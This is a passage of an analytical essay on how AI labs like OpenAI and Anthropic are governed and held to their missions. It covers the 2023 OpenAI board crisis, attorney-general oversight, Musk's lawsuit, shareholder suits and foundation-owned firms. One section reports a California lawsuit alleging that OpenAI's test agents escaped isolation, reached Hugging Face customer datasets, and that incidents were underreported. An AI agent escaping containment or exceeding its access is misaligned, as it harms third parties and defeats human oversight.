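Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and for years afterwards DeepMind's founders negotiated for independence under a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted something close to a nonprofit, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.

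By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned the shares and was paying for the research, and in 2019 it had waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind their computers, their earlier work and a staff under contract to Google. Their best chance to bargain was in 2014, when several buyers were interested and they could have made a special share a condition of the sale. They asked Google for an ethics board then, but Google's promise to set one up gave them no votes.

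xAI's case was much quicker. Musk founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to consider its effect on society. It had dropped that status by May 2024. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the state's records.

No foundation or trust had a vote on xAI's decision. A benefit corporation keeps its public purpose only as long as its shareholders want it to. In 2020, Delaware lowered the default stockholder vote needed for a benefit corporation to become an ordinary one from two-thirds to a simple majority, though the board must also approve. Under that rule, Anthropic's founders could supply the whole stockholder vote with their 50.1%, and the main obstacle would be the trust's directors, who had no equivalent at xAI.

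### Five days in November 2023

The board that dismissed Sam Altman had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Sutskever and the outside directors made up the majority.

Around noon in California on Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board announced it within the hour, citing his lack of candour. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening.

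On Saturday, November 18, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the board had fired Altman over a breakdown in communication between him and the board, not over malfeasance or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Most of the staff were left without a reason that seemed to justify the firing. Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and the directors began to negotiate. Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but no merger took place.

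On Sunday, November 19, Altman went to OpenAI's office for talks, wearing a visitor's badge. The talks failed. By then Murati wanted Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. The letter said Microsoft had assured the employees that there were jobs for everyone. It also said the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed by the end of the day. Murati signed,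 and so did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late in the evening of Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman did not immediately regain his own seat, and he agreed to an outside investigation.

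The directors' remark about destroying the company was a reasonable reading of their duty, though it sounded absurd to many employees. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, and a director could conclude that humanity would be better off without the company. But the directors could not carry out the threat in practice, because if they had let OpenAI collapse, most of its researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, under a board with no such mission.

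### What came out later

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. The investigators found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

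Sutskever gave a fuller account when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, which accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati. He sent the memo in a disappearing format because he feared that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

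Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to cheer the decision or to feel strongly about it. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had not anticipated destabilising the company.

### Why the board lost

Poor execution is the explanation with the most direct evidence, since the investigators and one of the four directors both described it. The board gave a serious but vague reason and never made its evidence public. It chose an interim chief executive who turned against the decision within two days. But some of these mistakes followed from a real difficulty. Consulting Microsoft or more of the staff would have won the directors allies, and might also have warned Altman. Toner said in 2024 that they had kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if he found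 out.

The evidence that money led OpenAI's employees to support Altman is mostly circumstantial. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, compared with about $29 billion earlier that year. An employee with a stake worth $1 million at the earlier price could expect to sell it for nearly $3 million. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. The sale gave employees a motive to sign the letter calling for his return, but nobody has published figures on whether those with the most to sell signed soonest, so it is unclear how many acted on that motive.

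Loyalty to Altman explains the first resignations better than money does. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday evening, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before employees knew what would happen to their shares. But loyalty doesn't explain everyone who signed the letter on Monday. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, and Sutskever had written it up. Both signed, apparently because by then they thought OpenAI would not survive without him. Other employees may have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. Once 500 names were on the letter, anyone who refused to sign risked being isolated at a company that might soon collapse.

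OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computing power to train its models and run ChatGPT. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing, data and rights to continue by itself. There is no public evidence that he threatened to cut OpenAI off, and he said he was willing to work with it whatever happened. Microsoft's computing power mattered more because it made it easier for OpenAI's employees to leave. Researchers who leave an AI company usually lose access to the chips and models they need, but these employees could expect to have both again at Microsoft within weeks, so the directors had to take their letter seriously.

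I doubt that any one of these would have been enough on its own. Loyal employees with nowhere to go could have protested for a week and then gone back to work. Microsoft's offer would have attracted few people if the board had persuaded them that Altman deserved to go. The money raised the cost of waiting to find out who was right. The board's mistakes mattered most because they left it with no supporters inside the company when the offer came.

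### What a new share class could change

Before removing a chief executive, directors can prepare properly by collecting evidence they can publish, finding a successor who knows the case against the chief executive and still wants the job, and deciding which senior staff to tell and when. A share class can't make directors do this, and more votes would not have helped OpenAI's directors.

Employees who own shares can have a financial motive to oppose the board. OpenAI's employees were waiting for one large share sale at a high price when the board dismissed Sam Altman, whom they associated with the sale. Holding regular small sales, or paying some staff in cash, would weaken that motive. A stock market listing also helps, because employees can then sell without the board's help once their lock-up ends. But they would still see the share price fall within minutes of a dismissal being announced.

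A company's dependence on a supplier comes from their contracts. Anthropic's suppliers hold stock without general votes, so they can't vote in elections, but one could still hire Anthropic's researchers. Some of their contracts would also make a crisis more expensive. Google can tie part of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, so a walkout that drove customers away could also reduce Google's funding. Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent for its chips, normally at 9% interest, but at 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost an extra $400 million a year.

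Anthropic is nevertheless in a stronger position than OpenAI was. It buys computing from several suppliers, so no single supplier could offer its staff everything they would be giving up. By Zinner's figures, it also expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the private sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the year after September 30, 2026. A new chief executive could meet those commitments while recruiting more staff.

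Anthropic's share classes might have their greatest effect on what loyal employees can do. Suppose the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei because he insisted on releasing the model with the worrying test result. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Amodei's co-founders could ask employees to vote with them to overrule the trust. They would not need a letter or a job offer from a rival, and everyone could stay at work meanwhile.

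An employee vote would be better than a walkout in some ways. Employees could vote without threatening to destroy the company, and if the ballot were secret they could support the trustees without their colleagues knowing. A formal vote would also give the trustees time to publish the test result and explain themselves. OpenAI's directors had only a weekend. But employees would risk much less by voting than by joining a mass resignation, and they would still own stock that a three-month delay could make less valuable.

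## Who can enforce the mission from outside

If a controlling body loses its power or never uses it, people outside have to hold the company to its mission. At OpenAI, this falls mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity. Anthropic has no charity above it, so most of the legal rights to enforce its mission belong to its shareholders. Both companies promise to benefit the public, but members of the public can rarely sue them for failing to.

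### The attorneys general and OpenAI's charity

A charity has no shareholders who might sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to do so. American states therefore leave enforcement mainly to their attorneys general. According to Delaware News, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they were formed elsewhere. Both attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation that works in California.

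Anyone can ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of letting its charitable assets go to private profit. In a letter to Bonta the next month, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with the law. It also treated the extent of Bonta's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law as disputed.

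Neither state took the restructuring to court. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Bonta's office investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, on nearly identical conditions. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection".

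### What OpenAI owes the two states

The best-known conditions concern the foundation's control of the company, its safety committee (the SSC) and the rule that puts the mission ahead of shareholders on safety. Others require most of the company's directors to be independent and allow only independent directors on its audit, compensation and nominating committees, which keeps Sam Altman off all three. But the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who sit on both the company's and the foundation's boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

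OpenAI also had to adopt its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed the requirement to adopt the charter but pointed out that the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation.

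Under the memorandum, California's attorney general is entitled to the following:

| Notice or information | Timing |
|---|---|
| Notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days ahead |
| Notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | In advance, with no set number of days |
| The contract that gives the SSC its approval right | Promptly |
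| Meetings with members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| Meetings with senior company managers | Every quarter, or more often if needed |
| A public report on the company's progress towards its mission | At least once a year |

Twenty-one days is little time to study a sale of control over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the period starts only when OpenAI's notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can also hire experts to review the deal and charge the foundation for them.

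An attorney general who received notice of a transaction and opposed it would still have to persuade a judge to stop it. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would settle disputes over the memorandum, which should spare the state a long argument about where to sue. The California Attorney General and OpenAI set no penalty for breaking the memorandum, and neither can end it alone.

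Specific promises are much easier to enforce than a general duty to the mission. If the foundation had missed the October 2026 deadline for adding a director who did not sit on the company's board, Bonta could easily have proved it. Suppose instead that the SSC had allowed the release of the model with the worrying cyberattack result because its members feared losing revenue. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene, since the foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the mission. But they would have to prove the committee's motive. The coalition therefore wants the attorneys general to require the SSC to write down its reasons for each important decision. This would be a very small burden on OpenAI, and without it a later lawsuit might have no evidence.

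The memorandum also sets no deadline for telling the attorney general about a safety incident. If one happened the day after a quarterly meeting, managers could wait almost three months to report it without breaking the agreement. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days.

Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him every material fact. If he found that it had hidden one, he could in principle still challenge the restructuring. But investors have already paid billions of dollars for ordinary shares, and a judge would probably hesitate to take those away. A narrower order, such as one requiring more staff for the SSC, seems more realistic.

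### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

After his 2025 settlement with OpenAI, Bonta said he would keep "a close eye" on the company. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July 2026 that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to a public records request. In September Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

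On November 16, Bonta sued both the foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched such tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

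No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the attack had not affected its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its own customers' datasets.

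Bonta based the suit on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities, so he could bring a similar case against Anthropic or Google. Under these laws he doesn't have to prove that the foundation's directors were disloyal to the mission, but that also means he could win without a ruling on whether they were. Because the foundation is a defendant, a court could still order it directly on how to oversee the company.

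Bonta is asking for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged roughly 53 incidents to investigators but not to the public. If each incident counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe about $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted each misled person as a separate violation, and by that count a million misled users would mean a $2.5 billion penalty for each defendant. Any penalty the foundation paid would leave it with less to give away, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might serve the public better than a large fine.

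Jennings told the Financial Times in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but Delaware has not announced a lawsuit of its own. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about OpenAI.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor, having given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had taken gifts meant for a charity and used them to build a business. He also claimed that they had enriched themselves unjustly and that Microsoft had helped. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos.

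California can join a private lawsuit over a charity or let someone sue in its name. Musk asked Attorney General Bonta's office to join his lawsuit against OpenAI, and it refused in April 2025, two months after he led the $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's charitable assets. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public and that he seemed to want those assets for his own purposes.

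On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue after learning of the alleged wrong, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and dismissed both claims as untimely.

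The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charity. They also did not decide the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. No appeals court had ruled by early December 2026.

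The deadline would be a problem for other donors too. They may hear of a restructuring years before they can tell whether it has harmed the mission, and by then they may have lost the right to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim. The verdict against Musk does not bind him, although his agreement not to object to the 2025 restructuring would make it awkward for him to challenge it.

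Musk was also an unusual donor, with a competing AI company and enough money for years of litigation. Someone who only wanted to protect the mission would probably have given up sooner. Although Musk lost, his lawsuit forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath and hand over documents. Much of what the public knows about the SSC's delays, Altman's outside investments and the 2023 dismissal comes from that case.

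### Shareholder suits under Delaware's PBC law

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. A hospital that lost its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack might be able to sue for its own losses, but not over the directors' neglect of the mission.

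Under Section 367, the shareholders who sue must also together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The $2 million figure applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made a lawsuit far easier to start. The table uses the closing price on November 20 and a count of about 16.9 billion shares, the count on which Anthropic based its 5% gift to the Public Benefit Fund.

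| Company | Shares needed | Value of those shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing | About 339 million | $28.1 billion at the offering price of $83 |
| Anthropic after listing | About 22,500 | $2 million at $88.91 |
| OpenAI, still unlisted | 2% of all shares | About $17 billion at its summer 2026 valuation |

Before the listing, an Anthropic co-founder with about 240 million shares could not have sued alone to enforce the mission. Now a thousand people with 23 shares each could sue together. The threshold is based on shares owned rather than voting power, so holders of Anthropic's nonvoting Class N stock also qualify. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation can each meet the threshold alone, but the foundation would have little reason to sue directors it can replace.

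Shareholders who sue might still lose. Suppose Anthropic's directors read the worrying test result, heard the safety team ask for three months and voted to release the model anyway. Delaware's standard is lenient, so a judge would probably uphold the decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Most directors could point to the revenue lost by waiting, the competition and the safeguards already in place. The shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never looked at the test result, because the decision would then have been uninformed.

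The shareholders would also gain little from winning. Delaware lets a PBC's charter protect directors from paying damages for balancing competing interests badly, provided they had no conflict of interest. The shareholders could then win only a court order, which would come too late if the model was already on sale. An order to delay a profitable model might also lower the value of their shares, and lawyers who work for a percentage of the damages would earn nothing.

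Shareholders who want more profit can use the same law. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock could claim that a three-month delay gave too little weight to its returns. The lenient standard would protect the directors here too. A stricter standard would help people enforce the mission, but it would also make cautious decisions easier to challenge.

Shareholders have other rights that might be more useful. Any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes and papers, with no 2% minimum. Investors in a listed company can also sue if its prospectus misled them. If Anthropic had misdescribed the trust's powers in its filing and the share price fell when the truth came out, buyers could claim their losses. This gives the company a reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but not to strengthen them.

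OpenAI's shareholders can also act without going to court, which poses a more obvious risk to the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though the investors can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its current 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares. If its stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74%. The foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors who expected investors to remove them might be less willing to vote for a costly delay.

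### Enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement

Anthropic's purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a careless trustee, so the trust agreement has to give someone else that right. The lawyers who drafted it said in 2023 that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but they did not specify the percentage or the period.

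To hold the trustees to the mission, Anthropic's managers would have to sue the people who choose most of the directors above them. Shareholders might sue if they thought the trustees cared too much about safety and too little about returns, but they have less reason to complain about trustees who let the company release a risky but profitable model. Neither California nor Delaware supervises Anthropic as it does OpenAI's charity. If a trustee became lazy, the best remedy would probably be for the other trustees not to renew that trustee's one-year term.

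### Public benefit reports

Delaware requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. It must cover four things:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about how far the company has met the objectives
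- an assessment of its success

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. It could set an objective of testing every model for dangerous abilities before release, and measure the percentage it tested. If Anthropic tested the model from the cyberattack example, found the danger and released it anyway, it could still report 100%. A standard based on how often managers overruled the safety team would reveal much more, but the law doesn't require one. The company also doesn't have to publish its report or have it audited by an outsider unless its charter or bylaws require it.

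Anthropic's 2026 report includes commentary from the trustees, which Delaware law does not require. The trustees read the company's Risk Reports and staff feedback in full, so they can tell readers whether the managers' account matches what they have seen. Their commentary will be most useful when they disagree with the managers. Outsiders can't see a warning the trustees give the board privately, but if the trustees published it, shareholders could ask for the minutes or use the warning in a lawsuit.

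OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year under its agreements with the two states. The Not For Private Gain coalition hopes the report will explain how directors who sit on both boards manage their two loyalties. The coalition also wants OpenAI to release the 2024 resolution setting out the SSC's authority, the terms of the foundation's warrant, and a plan for deciding when the charter's promise to help a rival would apply.

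### The critics' assessment of OpenAI

*OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its first year under the California memorandum. It is a campaign document by people who opposed the restructuring, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

The critics describe the two boards accurately but go too far on the SSC. They write that the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, but it contains no such clause. The foundation has a right to whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs from the company, but nothing in the memorandum requires it to use that right for the SSC. The committee may well be understaffed, but Bonta would have to argue that this breaches the directors' general duties, which is harder to prove than the breach of a specific requirement.

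The critics also write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. By their own longer account, the closures took about two years, and two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the restructuring. The critics also complain that OpenAI dropped "safety" from its mission statement. Under the memorandum, however, the nonprofit's legal mission at the restructuring remained the one in its certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere would not change its directors' duties.

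The EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras, Lia Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee. The coalition called the deal "self-dealing" because OpenAI's leaders own shares in Cerebras. Unlike the coalition, Bonta could obtain the minutes and find out who negotiated the price. If disinterested directors approved the contract on good advice, the accusation would be much weaker.

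### Securities regulators and new laws

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public gives the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a say. EyesOnOpenAI, which has more than 50 member organisations, wants the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses the risks of its structure. Aguilar and Bracy argue that investors need to know that a charity will still control the company, even if the charity sells its whole economic stake, and that the charity is legally bound to put its mission before the share price. They also object to an SEC proposal that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and the House Oversight Committee has opened its own investigation.

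The SEC protects investors, so it can't order OpenAI to be more careful with its models, but full disclosure could still help the mission. If OpenAI warned share buyers that the SSC might halt its most profitable model, they would find it harder to claim later that a halt had cheated them. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its founders' voting power and still sold all the shares it offered.

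Other federal action has little to do with the companies' structures. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy in a consumer protection investigation. The agency can decide whether a company misled its customers without knowing who elects the company's directors.

If Lévesque is right that AI companies follow the market whatever their legal form, rules for the whole industry should matter more than better promises from one company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary. A legal requirement would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI's directors could no longer argue that an audit would only help a less careful company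 get ahead.

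## Foundation-owned companies in other industries

The present structures of OpenAI and Anthropic date only from 2025 and 2026. Foundations in other industries have controlled companies for much longer, and have faced falling sales, takeover offers and open quarrels with their companies' directors.

### How an industrial foundation works

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. It has no owners who could sell it or demand dividends from it. A founder usually creates one by giving it shares in an established company, and can't take them back. The foundation's board governs itself under a charter, which typically requires it to keep the company going and often to give money to research or charity. The German engineering company Bosch and the Swiss watchmaker Rolex have owners like this, but the model is most common in Denmark.

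The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, through a wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings says it has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes. According to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*, an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, while investors trade the B shares on the stock market.

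Suppose a company has 100 shares, and a foundation holds 24 A shares with ten votes each and 4 B shares with one vote each. Everyone else holds the other 72 B shares. The foundation has 244 of the 316 votes, or about 77%, with 28% of the shares. Novo Nordisk's proportions are roughly the same.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, and the foundation says they also require it to keep a controlling interest in the company. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it therefore can't sell its whole economic stake and still choose the board. Its wealth remains tied to Novo Nordisk's share price. BioSpace reported that the assets of Novo Holdings fell by 34% in 2025, mostly because of a sharp fall in Novo Nordisk's market value.

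The foundation's control of Novo Nordisk also has limits that OpenAI's foundation doesn't face. Novo Nordisk's employees elect four of the directors. Amending the company's articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. The foundation holds 28% of the capital, so it will normally need other shareholders to agree to an amendment.

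### The Danish studies

Denmark has enough of these companies for economists to compare them with others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish limited companies a year. The study left out financial firms and very small ones.

| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Other companies |
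|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Closed, merged or taken over | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |

A higher share of equity means less debt. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, the economists found that this share was 11 percentage points higher at foundation-owned companies than at the others, and 8 points higher when they compared only large companies.

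The raw figures for departing managers are misleading because foundation-owned companies are bigger and have more managers to lose. After adjusting for this, the economists found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often. Managers were more likely to leave after a year of losses, and this effect was stronger than at family firms, so foundations seem to be patient with managers until the company loses money.

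Some of these differences shrink or disappear when foundation-owned companies are compared only with family firms. Foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close, merge or be sold, and the gap in equity fell to 6 points. Much of the benefit may come from having any committed long-term owner. A determined family can be just as hard to buy out as a foundation, although families also face deaths and inheritance disputes.

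Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, tested whether foundation-owned companies made more money, which the 2018 study did not. Using the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992, he found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. He called this surprising because foundation-owned companies don't aim purely at profit and their main owner can't spread its risks. The sample included only the largest companies, so it provides little evidence about foundation-owned firms that did badly and stayed small.

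The survival figures have a more serious problem, because founders typically give their companies to foundations late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting them. A company that failed at 25 failed too early to become foundation-owned, so it counts as a failure among ordinary companies. The economists partly corrected for this by comparing only companies that had reached 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies and 30% of the foundation-owned ones no longer existed by age 60.

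Founders' choices may also explain part of the difference in survival. Someone with a cautious, profitable company and loyal managers may set up a foundation because the company suits one, while the owner of a struggling company sells it. Thomsen and colleagues accept that the cause could run partly in that direction. To separate the two explanations, they would need companies that moved into foundation ownership for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a change in inheritance tax that affected only some founders. The "five times longer" figure in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* therefore doesn't show that a foundation would make a given company last five times as long.

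### Novo Nordisk's new board in 2025

Novo Nordisk was once Europe's most valuable company, but it launched Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity and then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. By October 2025 its shares had fallen 56% in a year, according to Fortune (2025). Lars Rebien Sørensen, the chair of the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, had run the company from 2000 to 2016. He thought its board had reacted too slowly in the United States, and in the summer of 2025 he pressed it to name a new chief executive sooner. The board appointed Mike Doustdar in July, and Sørensen began attending its meetings as an observer.

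The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping most of the existing members. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) wanted a "more extensive reconfiguration" before the annual meeting in March. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board said it had considered the foundation's voting majority and decided to call a special shareholders' meeting. On October 21, the chair, Helge Lund, and the independent directors announced that they would leave the board.

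At the meeting on November 14, seven directors stepped down and the shareholders elected Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund told the shareholders that it had not been possible to reach "a common understanding" with the foundation about governance or the board's future membership (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2025). Some investors protested, but the foundation had 77% of the votes and did not need their support.

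The foundation had described its role in the company as "arm's length". One analyst told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen of Reuters that the foundation's votes gave it "carte blanche to do whatever they want". The head of the Danish Shareholders' Association wanted an independent chair within 18 months. Other investors were more forgiving, including Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, who blamed the old board for strategic mistakes and thought shareholders might accept weaker governance for a while.

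The foundation succeeded where OpenAI's nonprofit board failed in 2023. Both had the legal power they needed, so the difference in votes explains little of the outcome. Sørensen had successors ready for the directors he replaced. He also kept the chief executive and backed his plans, so the company's executives had no reason to lead a revolt. And a drug company keeps its patents and factories when its staff leave. Removing a popular chief executive over a safety dispute would have been much harder.

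The change also reduced the foundation's distance from the company. Sørensen now chaired both boards, so the person best placed to tell the company's board that it was failing was also leading it. Only two of the five directors elected by shareholders counted as independent after the November vote, though the company planned to have at least four by March 2026. BioSpace reported that Sørensen intended to stay for two or three years and told investors that the foundation did not want this arrangement long term. He was still chair of the company at the March meeting, according to Novo Nordisk (2026).

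Majken Schultz, who chairs another Danish foundation, the Carlsberg Foundation, said she would never do what Sørensen did (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She said the brewer needs to understand any "red lines" the foundation has. This seems a good idea for an AI company too. If a foundation wrote down in advance which test results should delay a release, it would have less need to replace directors after a dispute had started.

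### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave nearly everything he owned to a trust that runs a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust held about a third of the chocolate company's shares and 77% of its votes. More than half of the trust's $5.8 billion was invested in the company's stock.

In December 2001, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify their investments. The trustees later decided to sell Hershey. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on July 25, 2002, Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. Residents and workers in the town feared for their jobs and started a "Derail the Sale" campaign. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2007) gives a day-by-day account of these events.

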